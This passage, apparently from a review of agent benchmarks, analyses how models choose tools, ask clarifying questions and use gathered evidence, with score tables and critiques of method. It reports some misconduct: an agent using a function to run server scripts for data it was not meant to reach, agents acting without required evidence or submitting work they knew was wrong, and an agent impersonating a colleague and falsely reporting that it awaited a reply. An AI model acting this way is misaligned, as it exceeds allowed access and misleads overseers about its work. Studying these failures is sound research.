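*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents that write code to work with copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The copies accept the same requests as the real services but are isolated from them, and every run starts from the same data. In one of the 224 tasks, the agent sets up a shared calendar for an astronomy group. It has to give a co-organizer access, schedule a meteor-watching party, find a time on Saturday evening when another member is free to help with the telescopes, add the party's location, and delete a canceled event. This takes at least seven requests to the service, compared with an average of 5.3 and a maximum of 24 across all tasks.

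In 147 tasks, the instructions leave out an identifier the agent needs, so the agent has to look for it. The agent also decides whether to send requests one at a time or write a script that sends them all.

The harness scores a run by comparing the service's data before and after the run. The task's author writes conditions that the changes must meet, such as exactly one new event with a certain title, and can forbid unrequested changes. As in τ-bench, an agent can pass through any sequence of actions that meets these conditions, and extra searches don't lower its score.

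Pysklo and colleagues recorded the smallest number of requests each task needs, which a tester could compare with the number an agent sent. They built most tasks by first drawing a random set of operations and then having a language model write a task that needs them. So the designers usually had a particular solution in mind, which the agent never sees.

### Making tools for another model to use

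*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) goes furthest in removing ready-made tools. The benchmark gives a model a description of some kind of work and asks the model to create tools for it. The model has to decide which functions should exist, name them, define their inputs and write the program that runs them. The hidden reference answers are 86 existing programs with 508 functions in total.

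The benchmark separates designing the functions from programming them. The model programs its own design in one setting and a reference design in another, so a failure in the second setting must come from the programming. A total of 9,441 hidden tests then call the functions directly, some with invalid or extreme inputs.

In a separate stage, a different model, Qwen3-14B, tries to complete a set of tasks with the new tools and then with the reference tools. The final score measures how well it does with the new tools relative to the reference ones. Since Qwen3-14B always does the tasks, a model that makes bad tools can't make up for them by using them cleverly.

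Xia and colleagues tested 14 models in two ways. Each model either wrote everything in a single response or had up to ten steps to run and repair its program. All scores below are out of 1.

| Model | Task score, single response | Task score, with trial runs | Match with reference design, with trial runs | Stricter hidden tests, with trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.372 | 0.604 | 0.867 | 0.246 |
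| Kimi K2 | 0.215 | 0.585 | 0.898 | 0.235 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.912 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.287 | 0.472 | 0.722 | 0.212 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.012 | 0.472 | 0.821 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.330 | 0.433 | 0.691 | 0.145 |

Letting models test their programs changed the ranking a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash went from eleventh place to third, while GPT-4.1 fell from second to ninth. Only 14% of Gemini's programs started when it had to write them in a single response, compared with 98% when it could test them. Its low score in the single-response test therefore came mostly from code that didn't run and had little to do with choosing the wrong tools.

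Even with trial runs, the models were much better at predicting which functions the reference contained than at making those functions work correctly. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

The comparison with the reference design penalizes a model that divides the work into different but equally useful functions. The task score only partly avoids this penalty, because the tasks suit the reference tools. A language model wrote the tasks from descriptions of those tools.

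Tool-Genesis also leaves out a decision that matters in practice, whether a tool is worth making, because it requires the model to make tools. Bechard and colleagues left that decision to Sonnet 4.6 in another experiment, where it could keep notes and scripts from one task to the next. It saved 25 files for ERPNext, 11 for ServiceNow and only 2 for GitLab, whose API it apparently knew well already. On ServiceNow its success rate rose by 3.4 points and its cost per task fell by 44%. Most of the files were recipes with warnings about pitfalls, so they were more like a manual than a set of tools. The researchers ran each platform's tasks only once, in a fixed order, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

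### A general interface is still a fixed interface

A defender of function lists can fairly object that a terminal is also an interface fixed in advance, because someone has to decide which programs the computer has, which services it can reach and what the agent may change. The critics' complaint would then apply to terminals too.

The objection is right, but a terminal still allows far more plans than a fixed set of functions, because the model can write a program of any length, with loops and conditions, as a single step. This also makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent with 83 functions doesn't order the iPad, it may have had a good plan that the functions couldn't carry out. A general interface usually allows a workable plan, so we can ask whether the model considered it.

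A model that can choose its tools often doesn't choose the most efficient one. Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 both a terminal and a web browser and advised it to prefer the terminal for work with data, but on ServiceNow it used the browser for 82% of its actions. It would take 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list of records, often running out of turns, while the agent with only a terminal needed a few requests. With both tools, it completed 72.1% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the terminal alone, at almost four times the cost.

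If an agent had always chosen the better tool for each task, it would have completed 89.1% of the tasks, based on which ones the terminal agent and the browser agent each solved. That figure is somewhat too high as a target because some of those successes were luck. Opus 4.6 completed 83.0% with both tools, more than with either one alone, so stronger models may choose better.

Another ServiceNow task requires an administrator to act as a different user. The terminal agents sent what looked like the right request and received a reply reporting success, but nothing changed, because the platform tracks the switch through browser cookies. The agents could have captured those cookies and sent them from the terminal, but none of them tried this, and they failed all ten tasks of this kind.

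Models sometimes find plans that a designer meant to exclude. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent with only ready-made functions used one of them to create a script and run it on the server, which gave it data that no function was supposed to provide. That function was effectively a general interface. It is hard to decide whether a benchmark should reward such a plan.

Giving a model a tool for considering alternatives doesn't seem to be enough to make it consider more of them. Xu and colleagues tested six sets of tools, one of which let the model record several explanations for a bug and its confidence in each. The models rarely kept more than one explanation open at a time.

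## How well do models decide what information to ask for?

A model that considers only one explanation has little reason to ask a question that could rule that explanation out. To ask well, a model has to notice that it lacks information, choose a question whose answer will help, and ask while the answer is still useful. Several groups have built tests of these decisions.

### What a yes or a no is worth

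Information theory limits how much a reply can reveal. If a model thinks the chance of a "yes" is *p*, the reply carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. *H* reaches its maximum of one bit when *p* is 0.5. When *p* is 0.1, it is only about 0.47. A "yes" would then be worth 3.3 bits, because it would eliminate nine tenths of the possibilities, but nine times out of ten the reply is a "no" worth 0.15 bits.

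The difference grows with the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions with even odds can single out one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. Twenty questions with a 10% chance of "yes" carry about 9.4 bits on average, enough to single out one among roughly 670. A question whose answer the model could already work out carries no information.

Bits measure how much a reply narrows the possibilities, which can be very different from how much it helps. Suppose a customer wants a replacement part, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance he wants it sent to his home rather than his office. If it asks, its chance of using the right address rises from 70% to 100%, so the question is worth up to 30% of the value of a correct delivery. Asking which of 16 gift-wrap patterns he prefers could yield four bits but be worth almost nothing.

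### Story puzzles

Yue and colleagues express good questioning as an optimization problem. Each action *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), and the model has a total budget *B*. It submits an answer *ŷ* to a problem whose hidden answer is *y*\*. The ideal way of choosing actions maximizes

P(*ŷ* = *y*\*), subject to Σ *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*.

Their question-and-answer tests allow up to 20 rounds per puzzle. The objective doesn't reward using fewer rounds, so a puzzle solved in six counts the same as one solved in twenty.

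Six models played 46 of the story puzzles, with Grok-4.1-fast as the judge. When they had to answer without asking anything, all six scored 0%, so none could guess or remember the explanations. With 20 rounds, Gemini-3-flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%.

Those percentages represent 14, 8 and 2 puzzles. Gemini's 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 45%, and GPT-5-mini's from about 9% to 31%. These intervals overlap a good deal, so the test is too small to establish which model is better, though Gemini's lead over Qwen3-max is too large to be luck.

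The paper also reports the average number of rounds each model needed, from 12.3 for Kimi-k2-thinking to 18.0 for DeepSeek-v3.2. These averages include only the puzzles a model solved, so a model that solves a few easy ones and fails the rest can look efficient.

A sample run shows how models waste questions. The puzzle concerns three brothers who have always slept in the same bed. The model asked whether the second brother usually slept in the middle, then whether the eldest did, and received a "no" each time. It then asked whether the narrator did, but only the narrator was left, so the answer added no information. It also used a round to ask whether the bed was a physical piece of furniture. The model found the solution in its twentieth and last round, and the run counts as a full success.

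The puzzles also test imagination, because a model can't ask about an explanation it hasn't thought of. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure other skills along with questioning.

### A math judge who knows the answer

The same six models also attempted 52 hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. The judge has the solution, and the model can ask it whether an intermediate claim is correct. Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9%, GPT-5-mini 73.1% and Kimi-k2-thinking 34.6%.

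For comparison, Yue and colleagues let each model make several independent attempts at each problem, using about as many tokens as its conversation with the judge. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. These scores were roughly 20–50% lower than those from the conversations, and the researchers conclude that testing models with repeated attempts underestimates what they can do.

But the judge supplies information that the independent attempts don't have. In one sample problem, the model has to count the lists of numbers that a certain operation can never reduce to zeros. The hard part is identifying those lists. The model proposed one condition after another, and at the sixth question the judge confirmed that a list is reducible exactly when it contains a zero or a pair of opposite numbers. The model never had to prove this condition or even be confident of it, and only a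 short count remained.

Other differences also favor the conversation. In it, a model can submit a wrong answer and keep going, while Grok's conversations were so short that the matching budget allowed only one independent attempt. Some of the problems are ambiguous. In one, a prisoner sends a message by blinking, at most once per second. The model's first question was about what that limit meant, which a solver working alone would have to guess.

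So the gap doesn't measure only the ability that repeated attempts had missed. A better control would give the model the same number of rounds with a judge that doesn't have the solution. Any gain that disappeared would have come from the judge's access to the solution.

### Web pages, poker and trust

The web-page task uses 50 screenshots. In a sample run based on a Reddit page, the judge answered "no" to 14 of the model's 20 questions. The model mostly asked about one feature at a time, and it asked twice about a back-to-top button and twice about a rules section. It could have learned more by first asking whether anything was missing from the right-hand column.

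Even perfect yes-or-no questions would yield only 20 bits in 20 rounds, which is far too little to specify a web page. Much of the score must therefore depend on the initial description and on how well the model writes web pages. The judge also affects the score, as one model scored 57.22 with one judge and 31.28 with another. Yue and colleagues found the broad order of the models fairly stable across judges, but a score means little unless the judge is named.

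The paper's two games have little to do with asking for information, because players can learn from what the others do but can't ask them anything. In poker, Gemini-3-flash won the most, averaging 31.8 chips per hand over 5,000 hands. Its average varied so much between the ten tables (a standard deviation of 42.4) that its four-chip lead over Grok could easily be luck. In the trust game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Qwen3-max earned 1.867 points per round, compared with 1.782 for a rule that copies the opponent's last move.

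In the three tasks with a judge, the model chooses its questions but can't decide to look something up, run an experiment or request an explanation instead. The tasks therefore provide some evidence about the quality of a model's questions, but very little about whether it would choose to work by asking them.

### Programs that ask the questions

*InteractBench*, by Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), has 322 programming-contest problems in which some of the data are hidden. The model writes a program in one go, which then queries a second program that holds the data. The model therefore has to plan its queries in advance, including how each one should depend on earlier replies.

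In one problem, the program must find the position of, say, the third zero in a hidden row of zeros and ones. It can request the sum of any stretch of the row. The sum of the first half shows which half contains the third zero, and the program can then split that half in the same way. This takes three queries for eight positions and 20 for a million. Checking the positions one by one could take a million queries, far more than the limit.

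On a single attempt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 55.4% of all the problems and 36.7% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.2 solved 54.2% and 34.0%. Li and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 150 of the problems, giving them the hidden data at the start.

| Model | Data given | Data hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 36.7% | 14.7% |
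| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 18.0% | 1.1% |

This is a better comparison than the math test because the same procedure checks the final answer under both conditions. The two Qwen configurations swap order between them, so a model's rank on fully specified problems can differ from its rank on problems where it has to obtain the data.

The drop partly reflects difficulties other than choosing what to ask. A program that is given the data can find the third zero with a short loop, so the programming is easier too. A program that queries must also follow a strict message format. Based on the paper's failure counts, wrong answers rose from about 19% of GPT-5.2's runs to 31%, which accounts for nearly half of the 26-point gap. Most of the rest came from programs that broke the format or exceeded the query limit.

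Exceeding the query limit accounted for 11.9% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's failures on the full set, but only 1.8% of failures by Qwen3-14B with reasoning off. The smaller model's share is lower because its programs more often fail for other reasons, such as not compiling, not because it uses queries more sparingly.

### Failing to notice that something is missing

When an ordinary request leaves out information, the gap is usually harder to notice than in a contest problem that says data are hidden or a story puzzle that is obviously incomplete. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 search questions that seem complete but aren't. Each describes an obscure target using only features that it shares with something more famous. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it. It sounds like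 baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game in which players hit a plastic puck with a long rod.

In each of ten rounds, the model can search the web, give its answer, or ask a yes-or-no question to a simulated user who knows the distinguishing details. Of 17 models, GPT-5 scored highest, at 13.7%. When the researchers put the details in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 67.9% and OpenAI's o3 scored 71.5%, so most of the difficulty lay in getting the details.

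GPT-5 asked only about 1.3 questions per task, although it was told in its instructions that its initial understanding was probably incomplete. On a sample of 50 tasks, raising the limit from five rounds to twenty increased the average only from 1.1 questions to 1.9.

Deng and colleagues then required models to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. GPT-5's accuracy on the sample reached 40% when it had to ask at least eight, twice its best result when it could choose how many to ask. This is strong evidence that it could ask useful questions but usually didn't recognize that it needed to. GPT-4o-mini asked between 11 and 17 questions per task under the same rule and never got above 6%, so its low accuracy must have another cause.

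Removing the search tool also helped. GPT-5 scored 25.2% when it could only ask and answer, almost double its score when it could also search. Of the eight models tested both ways, seven did worse with search and none did better, probably because they used their rounds to search for something that a search couldn't settle. Critics say a narrow tool interface conceals this kind of poor decision. A test that offered only questions would have given GPT-5 the higher score without showing that it tends to search when it should ask.

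The target was always the less famous candidate, so a model that acts on the obvious reading is always wrong. The obvious reading of a real request is often right, and a model that questioned it every time would be tiresome. The test can therefore show that these models ask too few questions when a request is misleading, but not how often they should ask in general. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

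### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Newer models had similar trouble in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). Its 300 tasks come from two existing benchmarks, one for database queries and one for repairing software. Annotators hid or muddled three to five pieces of information in each task. For example, a database request might include "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick", or refer to schools in northern California but list places in the south. The agent can ask a simulated human who knows the missing information.

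The researchers measure what share of the gaps the agent's questions resolve (recall) and what share of its questions concern a real gap (precision). They combine the two into a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall. If only four of its questions are relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

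| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
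| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in three tries.

The fall from 90.7% to 39.3% partly reflects an all-or-nothing rule, since an agent normally has to resolve every gap to pass. If Opus 4.6 resolves each of four gaps independently with probability 0.61, it resolves all four in 0.61⁴ = 14% of runs. It would then have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three tries, which is close to its actual score. An agent that finds most of the missing information can therefore still fail most of its tasks, so recall is a fairer measure of how well it asks than the pass rate.

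Many gaps in a request become visible only once the agent has looked at the data. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database requests and the simulated human but no access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent can't ask which of seven similar rating columns the user means until it has opened the database and seen them. A test that requires all questions at the start would not measure this ability.

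A model that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it, either. The researchers had a language model sort the failed runs into three broad categories, one of which was alignment. In 45% of the failures it put in that category, Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Counting unasked questions wouldn't distinguish these runs from ones in which the agent had no idea that anything was wrong.

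*Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses an incomplete version of SWE-bench Verified to test separately whether models detect that a report lacks information, ask about it, and use the reply. Models had difficulty telling complete reports from incomplete ones, but talking to the user about an incomplete report improved their performance by up to 74% compared with no interaction. These models therefore had more trouble recognizing when to ask than getting useful answers.

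A prompt that mentions missing information can make it easier for a model to notice when it should ask. *ClarEval* (2026) removes the goal or a premise from a programming task, or makes its terms vague, and instructs the agent to ask clarifying questions whenever a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details. This is a sensible way to study the questions an agent asks. But because the agent already knows that a request may be faulty, a good result wouldn't show that it would think to ask under ordinary instructions.

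### Asking the wrong question

Even when a model does ask questions, they can be poor. In one failed InteractComp run on the Hornussen task, the model searched three times and asked the user four questions, all about features of hockey such as pucks, sticks and ice. It was looking for support for its guess, and it answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence. Asking whether the players wear skates would have separated the two games at once.

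On the sample of 50 tasks, GPT-4o-mini asked 269 such questions, and Deng and colleagues rated 22% of them useful. GPT-5 asked 113, and they rated 38% useful. Together with the experiment on forced questions, this suggests that GPT-5's main problem was asking too few questions, while GPT-4o-mini's was asking poor ones.

Their classification of failed runs is less convincing. They attribute 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to overconfidence, meaning it answered with little interaction. They attribute 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to settling on the wrong candidate despite interacting and searching, and describe this as a problem of what to ask. But Sonnet 4 searched a lot and asked only about 0.7 questions per task, roughly half as many as GPT-5, so many of its failures could just as well count as failures to see that it needed to ask.

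The way the user replies also makes some difference. When the simulated user could give full answers instead of "yes", "no" or "I don't know", GPT-5's score rose from 13.7% to 25.7%, but Sonnet 4's stayed under 8% because it seldom asks questions.

Precision in HiL-Bench is the share of a model's questions that address one of the planted gaps. Low precision can mean that the model asked bad questions, but it can also mean that the model asked about real ambiguities the annotators overlooked, because the simulated human replies "irrelevant question" to anything outside the planted gaps. In the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved almost as many gaps as Opus 4.6, but only 36% of its questions addressed a gap, compared with 54% for Opus. Trinh and colleagues describe Gemini's questions as broad or poorly targeted, though some of them may have been reasonable.

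Training also seems to help models ask better questions. The same researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward for each relevant question and a penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. Its recall and precision improved, and it solved more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other, so it must have learned more than which details one kind of request usually leaves out. However, there were only 30 test tasks of each kind, and the researchers used the same sort of simulated human for the training rewards and the test.

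### Asking too late

A good question is less useful if the model has already built its work on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They stopped the agent from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needs with full instructions. Every agent received the same information whether or not it would have asked, so the experiment separates the effect of timing from whether the agent notices that information is missing and how well it asks.

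The results below come from two of the three sources of tasks: MCP-Atlas, which has short tasks with many tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which has software repairs. Some tasks lacked the goal (what the agent should deliver), and others lacked an input, such as which data to use. Each number is the share of cases that an agent solved at least once in three tries.

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% |
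|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned its goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone by the 30% mark, and all of it by the 70% mark. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action. An agent missing its goal should therefore ask almost immediately.

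Gulati and colleagues make the stronger claim that a clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but in their software repair runs, learning the goal at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%. Late information may have remained useful because a programmer can often rewrite a patch near the end. Some of these runs were also so short that all five injections happened at the same action, which would make timing appear to matter less. The clearest apparent harm from late information is the fall in success from 33% to 25% for inputs on MCP-Atlas. With 28 cases, that is a difference of about two and could easily be chance.

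Asking a question late should also cause more rework on larger jobs. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that build whole software projects from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect the architecture and the public interfaces. An agent that asks about such a requirement at the end may have to rebuild most of the project.

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on a third set of tasks, which simulates work in a company, to find out when models ask for information on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, first asking, on average, 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, first asking about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time.

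The models may well ask too late, but these sessions can't show that asking earlier would have helped. The evidence that a missing goal must be supplied early comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On the company tasks, agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with full instructions, and supplying the goal early was no better than supplying it late. Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% of sessions against 3%), although it asked later and less often.

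### When every test has a price

A question in most of these benchmarks uses up at most one round, but in medicine it can cost thousands of dollars. A doctor who orders every test will often find the disease. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test that counts this cost. The diagnostician, a person or a model, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then question the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only on request.

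A visit costs $300 no matter how many questions it includes, and it ends when the diagnostician orders a test. Test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
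| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a harness that has one model play a panel of five doctors. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

o3 on its own and the budgeted version of MAI-DxO are nearly equal in accuracy, but o3 on its own spent more than three times as much. The same model made the diagnoses in both, so the difference must come from how it chose its tests. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected that antibiotics had poisoned him, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early on that he might have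 swallowed something in the hospital and asked him. He admitted it, a test confirmed it, and the case cost $795.

This is good evidence that a model can interpret information well and still be wasteful in choosing what to ask for. But o3 didn't reach the cheaper result on its own, because it was following the panel's instructions to compare diseases, look for contrary evidence and weigh costs.

Nori and colleagues also found a flaw that could affect other tests with simulated informants. At first, the model with the case file replied "Not Available" when asked for a test that the original article didn't mention, which implied that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. The researchers replaced this reply with invented results that fit the rest of the case. The word "irrelevant" in the story puzzles and in HiL-Bench gives a similar hint, since it steers the model toward what the designers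 considered important.

The comparison with physicians is rough because they were all generalists, couldn't look anything up, and saw only the 56 most recent cases. In practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The cases also include no healthy patients, so a diagnostician who always suspects a serious disease and keeps testing pays for the tests but never loses accuracy by diagnosing a healthy patient with a disease.

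## Do models use the information they have gathered?

On its own, o3 wasted money on the wrong medical tests, but a model can also get the right result and ignore it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown chemical from its spectra, measurements that reveal how its atoms are arranged. The model guessed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement had three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted it anyway, on the grounds that simulations can be wrong.

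This run scores zero when only the answer is graded, the same as a run in which the model never checked its guess. Better search or more experiments might help a model that never found the decisive fact, but not one that found it and then gave an answer that contradicted it.

### Finding, deciding and acting

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a benchmark called SafeActBench to find out where agents go wrong between looking something up and acting on it. Its 656 cases cover customer service, engineering, law and finance, research, smart homes and healthcare. They fall into five stages:

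- **Judging (86 cases).** The agent says whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. It has nothing to look up or carry out.
- **Investigating (175 cases).** The agent must look up the facts that show why it shouldn't act, and then stop.
- **One action (131 cases).** The agent must gather the required evidence and then take exactly one correct action.
- **Chain (132 cases).** Later actions depend on earlier ones. A message to a customer may need the reference number of the refund.
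- **Branching (132 cases).** Some actions can happen in any order, while others must wait for the results of several earlier ones.

A program checks the trace as well as the outcome. An agent fails if it refunds a duplicate charge after looking up only a different charge for the same amount, even if the refund was justified. The agent may look things up in any order and by any valid route.

Each model ran in its usual harness and in a shared ReAct harness built with the Inspect software. The table gives the percentage of cases each model passed.

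| Model and harness | Judging | Investigating | One action | Chain | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
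| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 |

GLM-5.2 in ZCode ties for first at judging but comes last on chains, so a test of judgment alone would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to use it for a job.

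Most failures came before the agent had all the evidence. In the investigating stage, agents stopped too early in 22% to 63% of cases, depending on the model and harness. In the one-action stage, 37% to 67% of the runs that attempted an action did so before completing the required investigation. Agents that finished investigating before they acted passed at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten configurations. That figure may overstate how well agents use the evidence they gather, since they probably finished the investigation more often in easy cases.

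Models sometimes failed to use evidence they had gathered. GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a bibliography for a research review. It gathered all the required evidence, including the bibliography's identifier, `cites_filtered_v3`, but submitted `cset_filtered_61` instead.

The scoring is strict about what counts as enough evidence. In one branching case, Claude Opus 5 looked things up 21 times and completed three of the four steps of a compliance filing. The simulator rejected the last step because the model had never read one legal rule. We can't tell from the score whether reading the rule would have changed what the model did. The checking program seems reliable. Human reviewers judged 300 actions from the traces and found that it had wrongly accepted 3 and wrongly rejected 2.

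### Acting without the decisive record

Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the one-action cases and reran three of the configurations. The agents had acted in 84% to 98% of cases when the record was available, and they still acted in 47% to 53% when it wasn't, a total of 66 out of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. This doesn't prove that the agent noticed the record was missing, because it may have used the tool to ask for something else.

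A second version removed some of that doubt by giving the agents the relevant tool responses directly, still without the missing record. They acted anyway in 45 of 129 runs, about a third. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect.

The agents acted least often, in 22 of 129 runs, when the requester told them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, which one would expect to reassure them. Perhaps the claim drew their attention to a gap they would otherwise have overlooked, but the experiment didn't test that.

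### Ignored results in scientific agents

Ríos-García and colleagues looked for ignored evidence on a much larger scale. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, from simulating molecules to working out hidden electrical circuits. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses. They had Sonnet 4.5 label the hypotheses, tests, results and interpretations in 626 traces and draw a link wherever the text connected one to another. A result with no link to anything later counts as ignored.

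By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. They replaced a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26%, and in 71% they never revised a belief.

The 68% is easy to misread because a trace is counted even if the agent leaves only one result unused. If an agent collects 20 results and has a 5% chance of leaving each one unused, the chance that at least one goes unused is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This may be why Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 35%. Many unused results are harmless. The rate was highest (82%) in tasks with a well-defined procedure and lowest (60%) in tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses. We would expect the opposite if the measure mainly reflected bad science.

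How often a model revises its guess after contrary evidence is more informative. Sonnet 4.5 did so 41% of the time, GPT-4o 21% and GPT-OSS-120B 13%. An agent whose first guess is right has no reason to revise it, though.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid part of this problem by counting only evidence against the error that made the run fail. They had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. But Claude knew the runs had failed, and such evidence is easier to spot in hindsight. They also didn't compare these runs with successful ones, which may contain ignored warnings too.

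Their introductory example, from another team's published trace, is hard to dismiss. An agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the harness

Ríos-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the success rates. The language model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation. The kind and breadth of the task account for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix the way these agents reason.

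The conclusion is too broad for the experiment. The share of variation a factor explains depends on how much the tested options differ, and this experiment compared very different models in similar harnesses. The two harnesses gave the agent the same tools and differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. Neither harness managed memory or prescribed a plan, the features that seem to have changed scores so much on ARC-AGI-3 and CORE-Bench.

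In SafeActBench, changing the harness sometimes changed how an agent failed but had little effect on how often it failed. With ZCode, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of the one-action cases. With Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and never acted in another 37%. Its overall score was nearly the same with both harnesses.

### Supplying another run's evidence

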